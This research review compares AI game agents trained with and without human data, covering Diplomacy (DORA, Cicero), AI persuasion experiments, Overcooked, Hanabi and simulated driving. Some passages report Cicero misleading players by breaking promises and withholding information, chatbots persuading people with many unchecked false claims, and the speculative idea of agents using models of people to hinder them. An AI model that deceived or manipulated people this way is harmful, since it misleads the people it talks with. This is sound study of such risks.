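The third problem is predicting how people react. One expert wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do" and did not allow for vindictiveness. In one game, playing Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. Another expert said that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. A person may take revenge even if they lose centres by doing so, but DORA practised only with copies of itself, which played for the best score. A model of human play would help here even if no convention were involved.

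The experts' remarks are only a rough guide, because they disagreed about other agents. Two considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest agent, while the third called it very weak.

Later agents have continued to use human data. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to play no-press Diplomacy on games by an agent that imitates people, with piKL supplying the training targets. In a pool of five agents that played without searching, it scored 23.0%, against 20.8% for Meta's agent Cicero and 5.7% for DORA. DORA had relied on search in the tournament, so this test understates its strength. Xu and colleagues did not test how far an agent could get without human data.

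### Whose convention prevails

DORA struggled in the tournament partly because it was alone among people who shared conventions with each other. To see how the numbers matter, suppose that every player helps only those who use the same convention, that all DORAs share one convention, and that all the other players share another. Each player has six potential partners.

| DORAs in the game | Partners who share a DORA's convention | Partners who share another player's convention |
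|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

A lone DORA has no compatible partners, while each of the other six players has five. With six DORAs, the positions are reversed. The advantage shifts to the DORAs once there are four of them, even though no player's skill has changed. Each DORA only has to play as it learned to in training, without recognising the others or agreeing on a plan.

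The experiments with programs fit this model at the extremes. SearchBot averaged 26.6% against people on webDiplomacy but 1.1% alone among six DORAs. The human-start agent, which easily beat six SearchBots, scored 3.2% among six DORAs. But the model leaves out skill, so it would predict similar losses for a lone DORA and a lone SearchBot. The lone DORA scored 11.0%, ten times SearchBot's score. DORA may have been better at the parts of the game that need no partner, or a group of DORAs may treat outsiders more harshly than a group of SearchBots does.

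Bakhtin and colleagues did not test a person against six DORAs, so it is unknown whether people would do as badly as SearchBot. People might do better. SearchBot always predicts that the others will play like its human-trained network, but a person could notice which support orders the DORAs give and start to match them, especially over several games.

Gray and colleagues did put people in the minority, but among agents that had learned from human games. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention each played as the only person at the table. Against six copies of DipNet, an earlier agent that imitates people, their average score was 39.1% over 35 games. They averaged 22.5% against six copies of the network that SearchBot starts from, and only 5.7% against six SearchBots. Outnumbered people can therefore do well against weak agents but badly against strong ones. These agents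 followed roughly human conventions, so the players did not also have to learn unfamiliar ones.

Human data thus helps an agent in seven-player Diplomacy partly because it lets the agent fit in with the majority. An agent trained without it has to cooperate using people's conventions, and this greatly hurt DORA's results in the tournament. If most of the players were copies of the agent, a person would have to learn the agent's conventions instead.

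## Cicero and the role of human conversation

In the standard version of Diplomacy, players send one another private messages before each turn to propose joint attacks, promise support and try to learn their neighbours' plans. None of their promises is binding. DORA, the agent trained without human games, cooperated badly with people even in the version without messages, where orders were the only signals. In the standard game, it would also have had no language to negotiate in.

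Self-play does not teach an agent a language that people understand. Agents that practise together can invent signals that work well among themselves, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, point to earlier experiments in which people could not interpret such signals. English is a convention, and nothing in the game favours it over any other code, so an agent has to learn it from people. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, argue that practising with varied artificial partners cannot replace learning from people, because no set of partners could be varied enough to cover a language.

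### How Cicero connects words to moves

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero at Meta to play the standard game of Diplomacy. They took a language model trained on internet text and trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. A model trained this way writes what people tend to write, even when that doesn't fit the position. Two expert players on the team judged messages for 126 game situations and found that just 62% of those from a version that saw only the conversation were consistent with the board.

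The researchers trained the model to write each message to fit an "intent", a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. Records of human games do not include intents, and the orders that players finally gave are a poor substitute, since a player may have lied or changed plans after writing. So the researchers trained a second model to infer which orders the two players would give if the conversation stopped at that message, leaving out the 5% of turns in which the players' messages looked least honest. On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the inferred orders included the ones under discussion 97% of the time.

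During a game, the intent comes from Cicero's planner:

1. *Predict the other players.* A model trained on human games estimates everyone's orders from the board and the conversations. The planner then adjusts these estimates with human-regularised search, as Diplodocus did, so that it expects people to depart from their habits when they have a lot to gain.
2. *Choose orders.* The planner picks the orders that score best against these predictions, with a small penalty for orders that a person would be unlikely to give after the same conversations.
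3. *Choose a request.* Among the orders that the recipient might plausibly give, it picks the ones that help Cicero most.
4. *Write the message.* The language model drafts messages that fit both sets of orders, and filters reject the poor ones.

Cicero repeats these steps whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and withdraws its own. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that France also gives up two provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving the provinces would expose it.

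The main filter is a set of 16 classifiers that the researchers trained to tell human messages from deliberately spoiled ones, such as messages that name the wrong province. The filter rejected 53% of message drafts in Cicero's games against people. A second filter removes drafts that contradict Cicero's planned orders. A third estimates how the recipient would react and removes drafts that would hurt Cicero, such as one that reveals an attack.

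Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero to write about the orders it currently plans to give, for the sake of honesty and coordination. It can still mislead people, because it may change its plan after making a promise and it withholds information that the misled player would want.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Its 82 opponents did not know that one of the players was an AI, and only one voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

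Cicero's average score was 25.8%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so its six opponents averaged (100 − 25.8)/6 ≈ 12.4%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five.

Diplodocus scored 26% to 27% in its tournament, where players could not send messages. The comparison is rough because the opponents and time limits were different, but Cicero did about as well with conversation as Diplodocus, its predecessor, had done without it. This could mean that Cicero wins because of its planner and that its messages only keep it from being left out of alliances.

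Some results from simulated games suggest that planning was important. Brown and colleagues set one Cicero against six "imitation agents", which copied human orders and messages without planning, and it scored 32%. A lone imitation agent scored 4.5% against six Ciceros. The part of Cicero's planner that judges positions had learned through self-play. When the researchers replaced it with one that had learned only from human games, Cicero's score against the imitation agents fell from 32% to 25.8%. Self-play therefore added a good deal to what Cicero had learned from people.

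Conversation changed how Cicero played. Its support orders in the league fitted other players' moves better than the orders it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They were still less well coordinated than those of pairs of human players.

### Taking the messages away

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure what the messages were worth. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero held all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. The three that could talk did so in one of three ways, with 60 games for each:

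- *Natural language.* They used Cicero's ordinary English messages.
- *Game actions only.* Messages went through only if a parser, a program that turns sentences into a machine-readable form, found a statement about the game in them.
- *Random messages.* They sent messages picked at random from old games.

Copies of Cicero restricted to game actions did best, but finished with only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia, a country of middling strength, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's results depend on tactics and that its ability to communicate plays no clear role.

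The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It compares sensible messages with random ones, so it does not measure the value of talking over silence. The interval also includes a gain of nearly one centre, which is substantial when the average player has fewer than five. The advantage of playing France is a useful comparison, but it is large, so a smaller effect from messages could still be substantial. Each copy that could talk also had only two others to talk to.

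A more serious problem is that every listener was a copy of Cicero. Brown and colleagues had already found that talking more to Cicero has a negligible effect on the outcome. Against imitation agents, however, silent agents did badly no matter how good their strategy was, and scores rose almost exactly in line with the number of messages sent, whatever the messages said. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, and the imitation agents had learned this pattern so crudely that almost any message won them over. Real people are presumably harder to win over than the imitation agents and easier than Cicero, so neither result measures the value of conversation with people.

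Human data could still matter even if messages were worth nothing. Without messages, Cicero still predicts other players with a model of human play. The self-play that taught it to judge positions started from networks trained on human games, and a penalty kept it close to human play throughout. According to Brown and colleagues' list of Cicero's components, nearly all of them depend on human games, including the classifiers that reject bad messages and the model that decides when to write. The tournament without messages, where Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, is a better guide to what human data adds to the planning.

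### Cicero against people who expected a bot

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

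A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games (24 × 99/168) if every seat had had the same chance. The copies also shared one set of conventions and usually outnumbered the people. The average number of supply centres at the end of the game is more informative than the number of wins, since it compares players of the same country.

| Country | Cicero's centres | People's centres | Cicero's lead |
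|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Cicero did better than people with every country, though barely with Italy. With the countries weighted equally, it averaged 6.0 centres and people averaged 3.3. Some of the figures for individual countries come from few games. For example, only five people played England.

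The researchers counted a suggestion in a message as persuasive if the recipient had not already planned the move but then made it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and did not make it. Their parser detected both automatically.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
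| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People took up other people's suggestions about twice as often as Cicero's. The difference may come partly from what the messages said and partly from who sent them. The players knew that bots were taking part and became good at spotting them, scoring 0.81 out of 1 by the end of a game on a measure that combines how many of the bots they found with how often their guesses were right. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where nobody expected a bot.

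The figures on broken commitments are weaker evidence. An expert who checked a sample found that only about half of the broken commitments the parser flagged were real. The parser also missed lies about alliances, which do not mention a particular move. But the players' own labels show that people lied deliberately. They admitted to 318 lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to one another. They recognised only five of the 45 lies that they told one another.

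Cicero's lack of persuasiveness did not hurt its play much. It was also hard to persuade, because its planner checked whether a suggested move was good for Cicero before following it. A player who wanted to exploit its trust had to offer a plan that looked good on the board. This is an advantage in a game where everyone tries to persuade everyone else, and it does not depend on being persuasive.

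Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 more games in which people would face a Cicero limited to messages about moves, but they did not report results. Such games would directly measure the value of ordinary conversation, though Cicero would still have its human-trained planner.

### AI persuasion since Cicero

Cicero's difficulty in persuading people is weak evidence about more recent language models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that early AI systems were on average about as persuasive as people, and that studies from 2025 and 2026 found some chatbots approached or surpassed the persuasiveness of ordinary online workers. Other studies found that chatbots could shift voters' preferences and persuade people to adopt or give up conspiracy beliefs.

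Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and experts persuaded 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several leading language models. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by giving information. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

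| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

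The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted the shift in opinion.

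Many of those claims were false, and people were bad at noticing. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An AI could therefore mislead people without any special skill at lying, by making many claims that nobody checks.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

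Most of these effects faded. Among people contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The conversations were also text exchanges between strangers, with little at stake. A Diplomacy player who follows bad advice may lose the game, which is one reason the AI's success here does not contradict Cicero's failure.

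### The missing comparison

All the AI persuaders in these experiments had learned from human text. No experiment has compared a persuader trained on human data with one trained without it, so persuasion has no equivalent of the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

In the experiment that slowed the AI down, it lost about 4 points and kept roughly 10. Human text gave the model its English, its facts about British policy and whatever it had learned about which arguments people find convincing. The experiment does not show how much each of these contributed to the remaining 10 points, so a model of human psychology might account for most of them or very few.

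Researchers cannot remove all human data from a chatbot's training, because it would then be unable to speak. They could instead train one language model on ordinary text and another on ordinary text with debates, advertising, negotiation and psychology removed. If the second model were equally fluent and well informed but changed people's opinions much less, the difference would roughly measure how much the first had learned from records of people persuading each other.

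Diplomacy allows a cleaner test. As Wongkamjan and colleagues describe, programs have long played it using DAIDE, a fixed syntax for proposing alliances and moves. If human players chose their messages from a similar menu, an agent trained entirely by self-play could negotiate with them. A second agent could learn from human games after a parser had translated the messages into the same format. Researchers could then compare how well the two agents scored against people and how often people followed their suggestions.

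The menu would fix each message's literal meaning, but not when people believe it. An agent trained only with copies of itself might learn to ignore promises, or to use an offer of support as a private signal for something else. It might also learn that keeping promises is to its advantage, if its copies remembered who had broken them. It is unknown whether that would be enough to persuade people.

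## Overcooked and Hanabi with varied artificial partners

In seven-player Diplomacy, an agent that had practised only with copies of itself cooperated badly with people. Fully cooperative games isolate this problem because all players share one score. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. They have tried to replace human data either by training an agent with many different artificial partners or by preventing it from learning arbitrary conventions.

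### Overcooked with a model of people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a serving counter. Both earn 20 points for each soup. The five kitchens pose different problems. In one, the cooks walk around a ring-shaped corridor and block each other unless they go the same way.

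In a zero-sum game such as Go, an agent can safely assume that its opponent plays perfectly, because any mistakes only help the agent. The same assumption is risky in a cooperative game because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a partner's mistakes hurt the agent. In their example, an agent expects 8 points, but its human partner errs and both get 1.

To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half the data to train a behavioural-cloning model. They trained an agent to play as well as possible with that model. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a small population of agents that practised together. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two.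 Its overall lead over each was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The other agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. In the ring-shaped corridor, it kept to one direction and collided with the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and sometimes gave way itself.

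Another possible explanation is that the agent learned to cope with a wider range of situations, because a behavioural-cloning model plays more erratically than a self-play partner. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agent from the population also did badly, though that population had only three members.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gave an agent much more varied partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

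1. *Build a pool of partners.* The researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they could settle on different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. They kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it scored half as much as it eventually would, and the finished one. The two earlier versions stand in for less skilled players.
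2. *Train a best response to the whole pool.* A new agent practised with partners drawn at random from these 96. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

The earlier versions required no extra training, since the researchers only had to save them along the way. Fictitious self-play also uses old versions, but does so to keep an agent from forgetting how to beat them.

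Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One learned by self-play, and one came from a population of 32 agents that learned together (population play). The third trained with a behavioural-cloning model, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute rounds with a shuffled series of partners and earned 10 cents per soup. After every second round, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

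The table shows how strongly the results favoured Fictitious Co-Play. Each figure is a t-statistic, which is a difference divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to luck.

| Fictitious Co-Play compared with | Soups delivered | People's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Agent trained with a behavioural-cloning model | 7.8 | 2.0 |
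| Fictitious Co-Play without the earlier versions | 14.4 | 3.0 |

The evidence on soups delivered is much stronger than the evidence on preferences. People preferred Fictitious Co-Play to the agent trained with the human model, but the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.047). They clearly preferred the agent trained with the human model to the one from population play (p = 0.003), although the two delivered about the same number of soups.

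Practising with partners of limited skill was essential. In longer simulated rounds with a model of human play, the Fictitious Co-Play agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The less skilled partners probably helped because people in the study often stood still, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised the average with the human model from 8.4 to 10.6 soups, but using 128 agents raised it only to 10.8.

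These results show that varied partners can be better than a small amount of human data. The behavioural-cloning model had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) found that results depend heavily on how researchers build the human model. In their tests with simulated people, agents that trained with a simple behavioural-cloning model did worse than self-play agents. The best agents trained with a human model that the researchers made by adjusting a self-play agent to fit the human games. That model already knew how to cook, so it only had to learn from the games how people fall short of perfect play. Yang and colleagues argue that training without human data won't be enough for tasks that depend on the subtleties of human error.

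### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Conventions matter much more in Hanabi, a game for two to five players. Players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding recovers a token. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25, but most experiments below score a game as zero if the team plays three wrong cards.

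Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so skilled players use them to communicate more than their literal content. Agents trained by self-play do this too, but in ways a new partner could not guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced Other-Play, a training method that removes some of these codes. The rules treat all five colours alike, so swapping their names doesn't change the game. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to rearrange them. During training, Other-Play shuffles the colours so that an agent and its partner may see different ones. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" stops working, because the partner may see the hint as "blue".

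A simpler game shows why this helps agents that have not trained together. Two players must choose the same one of ten levers without talking. A match scores 1 point on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-Play treats the nine levers as interchangeable and learns to choose the tenth, which always scores 0.9 with another agent trained the same way.

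Other-Play works only if the designers can identify such symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding them is computationally hard in general. With colours shuffled, agents can still develop codes that don't depend on colour.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) starts from the literal meaning of each hint. A first-level agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the hint "red" tells it only that certain cards are red. A second-level agent assumes that past actions came from a first-level agent, a third-level agent assumes a second-level one, and so on.

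Conventions can then develop gradually from the literal meaning of hints. Suppose a partner points out a card that has a 40% chance of being playable, based only on the literal hint and the visible cards. If first-level agents point out playable cards three times as often as unplayable ones, a second-level agent can work out that the chance is (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67% and treat the hint as a suggestion to play the card. Separately trained agents tend to arrive at similar conventions this way because they all start from the same literal meanings.

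### Hanabi partners with real people

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reviews earlier studies of people playing Hanabi with AI. Other-Play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did. But as in Overcooked, people's opinions of a partner depended on more than the score. Siu and others (2021) found that people preferred agents that followed hand-written rules to agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though the teams scored about the same.

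Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 games in which 228 people each played with one or more of three hand-written agents. For every card a person played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards. This chance averaged between 38% and 41% with all three agents. But the plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, an agent that ignores how a person might interpret its hints, and 14.4% of the time with the better of the two agents that do consider this. The difference also appeared when the same people played with different agents, which matters because two participants supplied more than half of the plays.

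Programmers wrote a simple theory of how people understand hints into the two better agents. In the safety proposals' terms, this theory is a human model, though the agents did not learn it from human examples.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used far more human data, about 240,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. One agent was a best response to a behavioural-cloning model of these games. Another, piKL3, trained with models of players of different strengths and, like Diplodocus in Diplomacy, was penalised for straying from human play. Fifty-six volunteers each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which.

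| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The averages for all volunteers have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the agents' lead over the human experts is uncertain. Experts did much better with each other, probably because they knew the same published conventions. The study included no agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues considered comparison with such agents unfair, since they scored about 16 with a behavioural-cloning model while the study's own agents scored about 23. But the study's best-response agent had trained with the model used to test it. It scored 23.2 with that model and 16.7 with the volunteers, so scores with simulated people can be much higher than scores with real people.

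### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

A fairer comparison gives every agent the same unfamiliar partners. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built "human proxies", programs that imitate people. They trained behavioural-cloning models on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. They kept the proxies private and released only 1,858 of the games for training. Each agent in the table played 1,000 games with the proxies.

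| Agent | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a behavioural-cloning model | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Human-regularised training | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Behavioural cloning alone | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| *For comparison:* best response to a model of the full dataset | About 101,000 | 22.6 |

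Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small human dataset. With the full dataset, the best response scored 1.6 points higher than off-belief learning, but the proxies had learned from the same dataset, which probably helped it. In three-player games, the best response with full data scored 18.8 and the best self-taught agent scored 12.9. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test, so the gap might be smaller with one included.

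The methods did not have equal resources either. Dizdarević and colleagues used an off-belief agent that its developers had already trained, but had the resources for only one training run of Fictitious Co-Play. They did not test any agents with people. The choice of imitation model matters, since off-belief agents had scored only about 16 with the behavioural-cloning model that Hu and colleagues mention.

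*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures conventions by how much less often a player's cards fail than literal information predicts. The difference was 26 percentage points for people on hanab.live. For off-belief agents playing with each other, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A partner who simply points out playable cards also raises this measure. In situations where both people and agents used conventions, people were about as close to level 2 agents as to level 5 agents.

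Most of the remaining difference came from hints that point to one card to convey something about another. When people played a card after a colour hint of this kind, the play failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, compared with 14 for level 5. People also made such plays about nine times as often as level 5 did. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions, so off-belief learning may have missed something that people also rarely invent on their own. However, these plays were under 3% of the total, and level 5 averaged 24.2 points in games with other level 5 agents, compared with 18.5 for the human games.

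### Can variety replace human data?

Varied partners worked in Overcooked but not in Hanabi, where Fictitious Co-Play scored 14.0 despite training with a pool of 144 partners from 36 separate runs. One likely reason is the number of conventions a partner might follow. Three two-way choices allow eight conventions. If 32 partners each settle on one at random, the chance that none shares a given person's convention is (7/8)³² ≈ 1.4%. Ten two-way choices allow 1,024 conventions, and the chance rises to (1023/1024)³² ≈ 97%.

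This makes the problem look somewhat harder than it is, because an agent may learn to handle each habit separately and then combine what it has learned. But Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might need unrealistically large populations of training partners. Hanabi's hidden cards add to the difficulty because an agent that misunderstands a hint may not find out until it has lost a life.

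Much of the recent support for training without human data also comes from small settings. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained agents that coordinated with people on a small artificial task by using resemblances between signals and their meanings, as people do when they hold up three fingers to mean three. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tests a more varied training programme on five layouts, with a model in place of people. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a version of Hanabi with only three colours and three numbers.

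The best evidence from a larger game, Hanabi, is for off-belief learning, which does not depend on varied partners. It works because the game's rules give every hint a literal meaning that people and agents share. Diplomacy's rules don't define what English sentences mean, so the method would not have taught Cicero English. It might help a Diplomacy agent that negotiates with a fixed menu of messages, if the rules made some of those messages binding or checkable.

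For Overcooked, the claim that varied artificial partners can replace human data is well supported, at least when the human data is limited. For full Hanabi, the evidence suggests that a good method without human data can beat one that uses human data poorly and come close to one that uses it well, but this evidence comes only from play with simulated people. A direct test would pair volunteers with an off-belief agent and with piKL3 in the same study.

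### From cooperating with people to outplaying them

An agent can be a poor partner and still a strong opponent. The Overcooked agent that blocked the corridor acted as if its partner would play the way it did. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on a similar assumption about its opponent, which usually does no harm in Go. Poor results in cooperative games are therefore weak evidence that excluding human data would stop an AI from beating people.

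Good results in cooperative games are more relevant to the safety proposals. The Fictitious Co-Play agent trained without people or human examples, but it could adapt to a stranger's habits within a one-minute round. Knowing which pot someone is about to use would be just as useful for getting in their way as for helping them. An agent rewarded for hindering people could perhaps learn to use the same information against them, though Strouse and colleagues did not try this.

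Without human data, learning to outplay people is probably harder than learning to cooperate with them. A partner tries to be understood and makes allowances. In Carroll and colleagues' study, for example, people learned to step out of the self-play agent's way. An opponent hides their plans and changes any habit the agent begins to exploit. Cooperative games also give an agent little practice at persuasion. In Hanabi, the players want the same result and every hint must be true, so an agent cannot gain by deceiving its partner, who has no reason to suspect it of lying.

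An agent needs both skills in Diplomacy. Training with a pool of partners from many separate runs might have made DORA a better ally and helped it win more often against people, without using any human games. But Diplomacy allows far more ways to cooperate than Overcooked does, and two separately trained DORAs already failed to work together.

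## Thirty minutes of human data in simulated driving

The Diplomacy and Hanabi agents that learned from people used thousands of recorded games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data it takes to change an agent's behaviour. They trained driving agents in simulation with between zero and 30 hours of human data.

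Driving is a mixed-motive game. Each driver wants to reach their own destination, but all want to avoid a crash, and they do so partly by following conventions such as keeping to one side of the road. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side, as long as its copies did the same.

### Self-play with a little human driving

The simulator recreates nine-second traffic scenes that the self-driving car company Waymo recorded on real roads. One neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene. Each earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no other rewards. Training covered 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of simulated driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

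For the version they call spiced self-play, the researchers first trained a behavioural-cloning model on recordings of Waymo's own car with an expert human at the wheel. The smallest set had 67 recordings, about ten minutes of driving, and the largest had 12,000, about 30 hours. They then trained the agent by self-play as before, with an added penalty:

λ Σ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)]

Here τ(a) is the probability that the cloned model gives to action a, π(a) is the agent's probability, and λ is 0.075. The penalty is the one from human-regularised search in Diplomacy with π and τ swapped, so it is largest when the agent almost never does something that people often do. Suppose the cloned model waits at a junction 90% of the time and otherwise goes. The sum is 0.37 for an agent that waits half the time and 3.82 for one that waits 1% of the time.

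Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In each scene, an agent drove one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. A trip was clean if the agent reached its destination without a collision and without leaving the road.

| Human demonstrations | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road events | Clean trips |
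|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| *For comparison:* SMART, 52 days, no self-play | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, a difference well outside the reported margins of error. But off-road events more than doubled, and the share of clean trips hardly changed. Collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, perhaps because recorded cars cannot brake for a slower agent in front of them.

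Ten minutes of data also reduced at-fault collisions, but it raised total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%. The model cloned from it was probably too poor a guide, since it completed only 24% of trips cleanly on its own. The 30-minute model completed 37%, yet the agent trained with it reached 96.8%. The agent therefore learned to drive mainly through self-play, and the recordings changed its driving style. SMART, a model trained to imitate traffic on Waymo's full training set, had far more human data but did worse than the 30-minute agent on collisions and clean trips.

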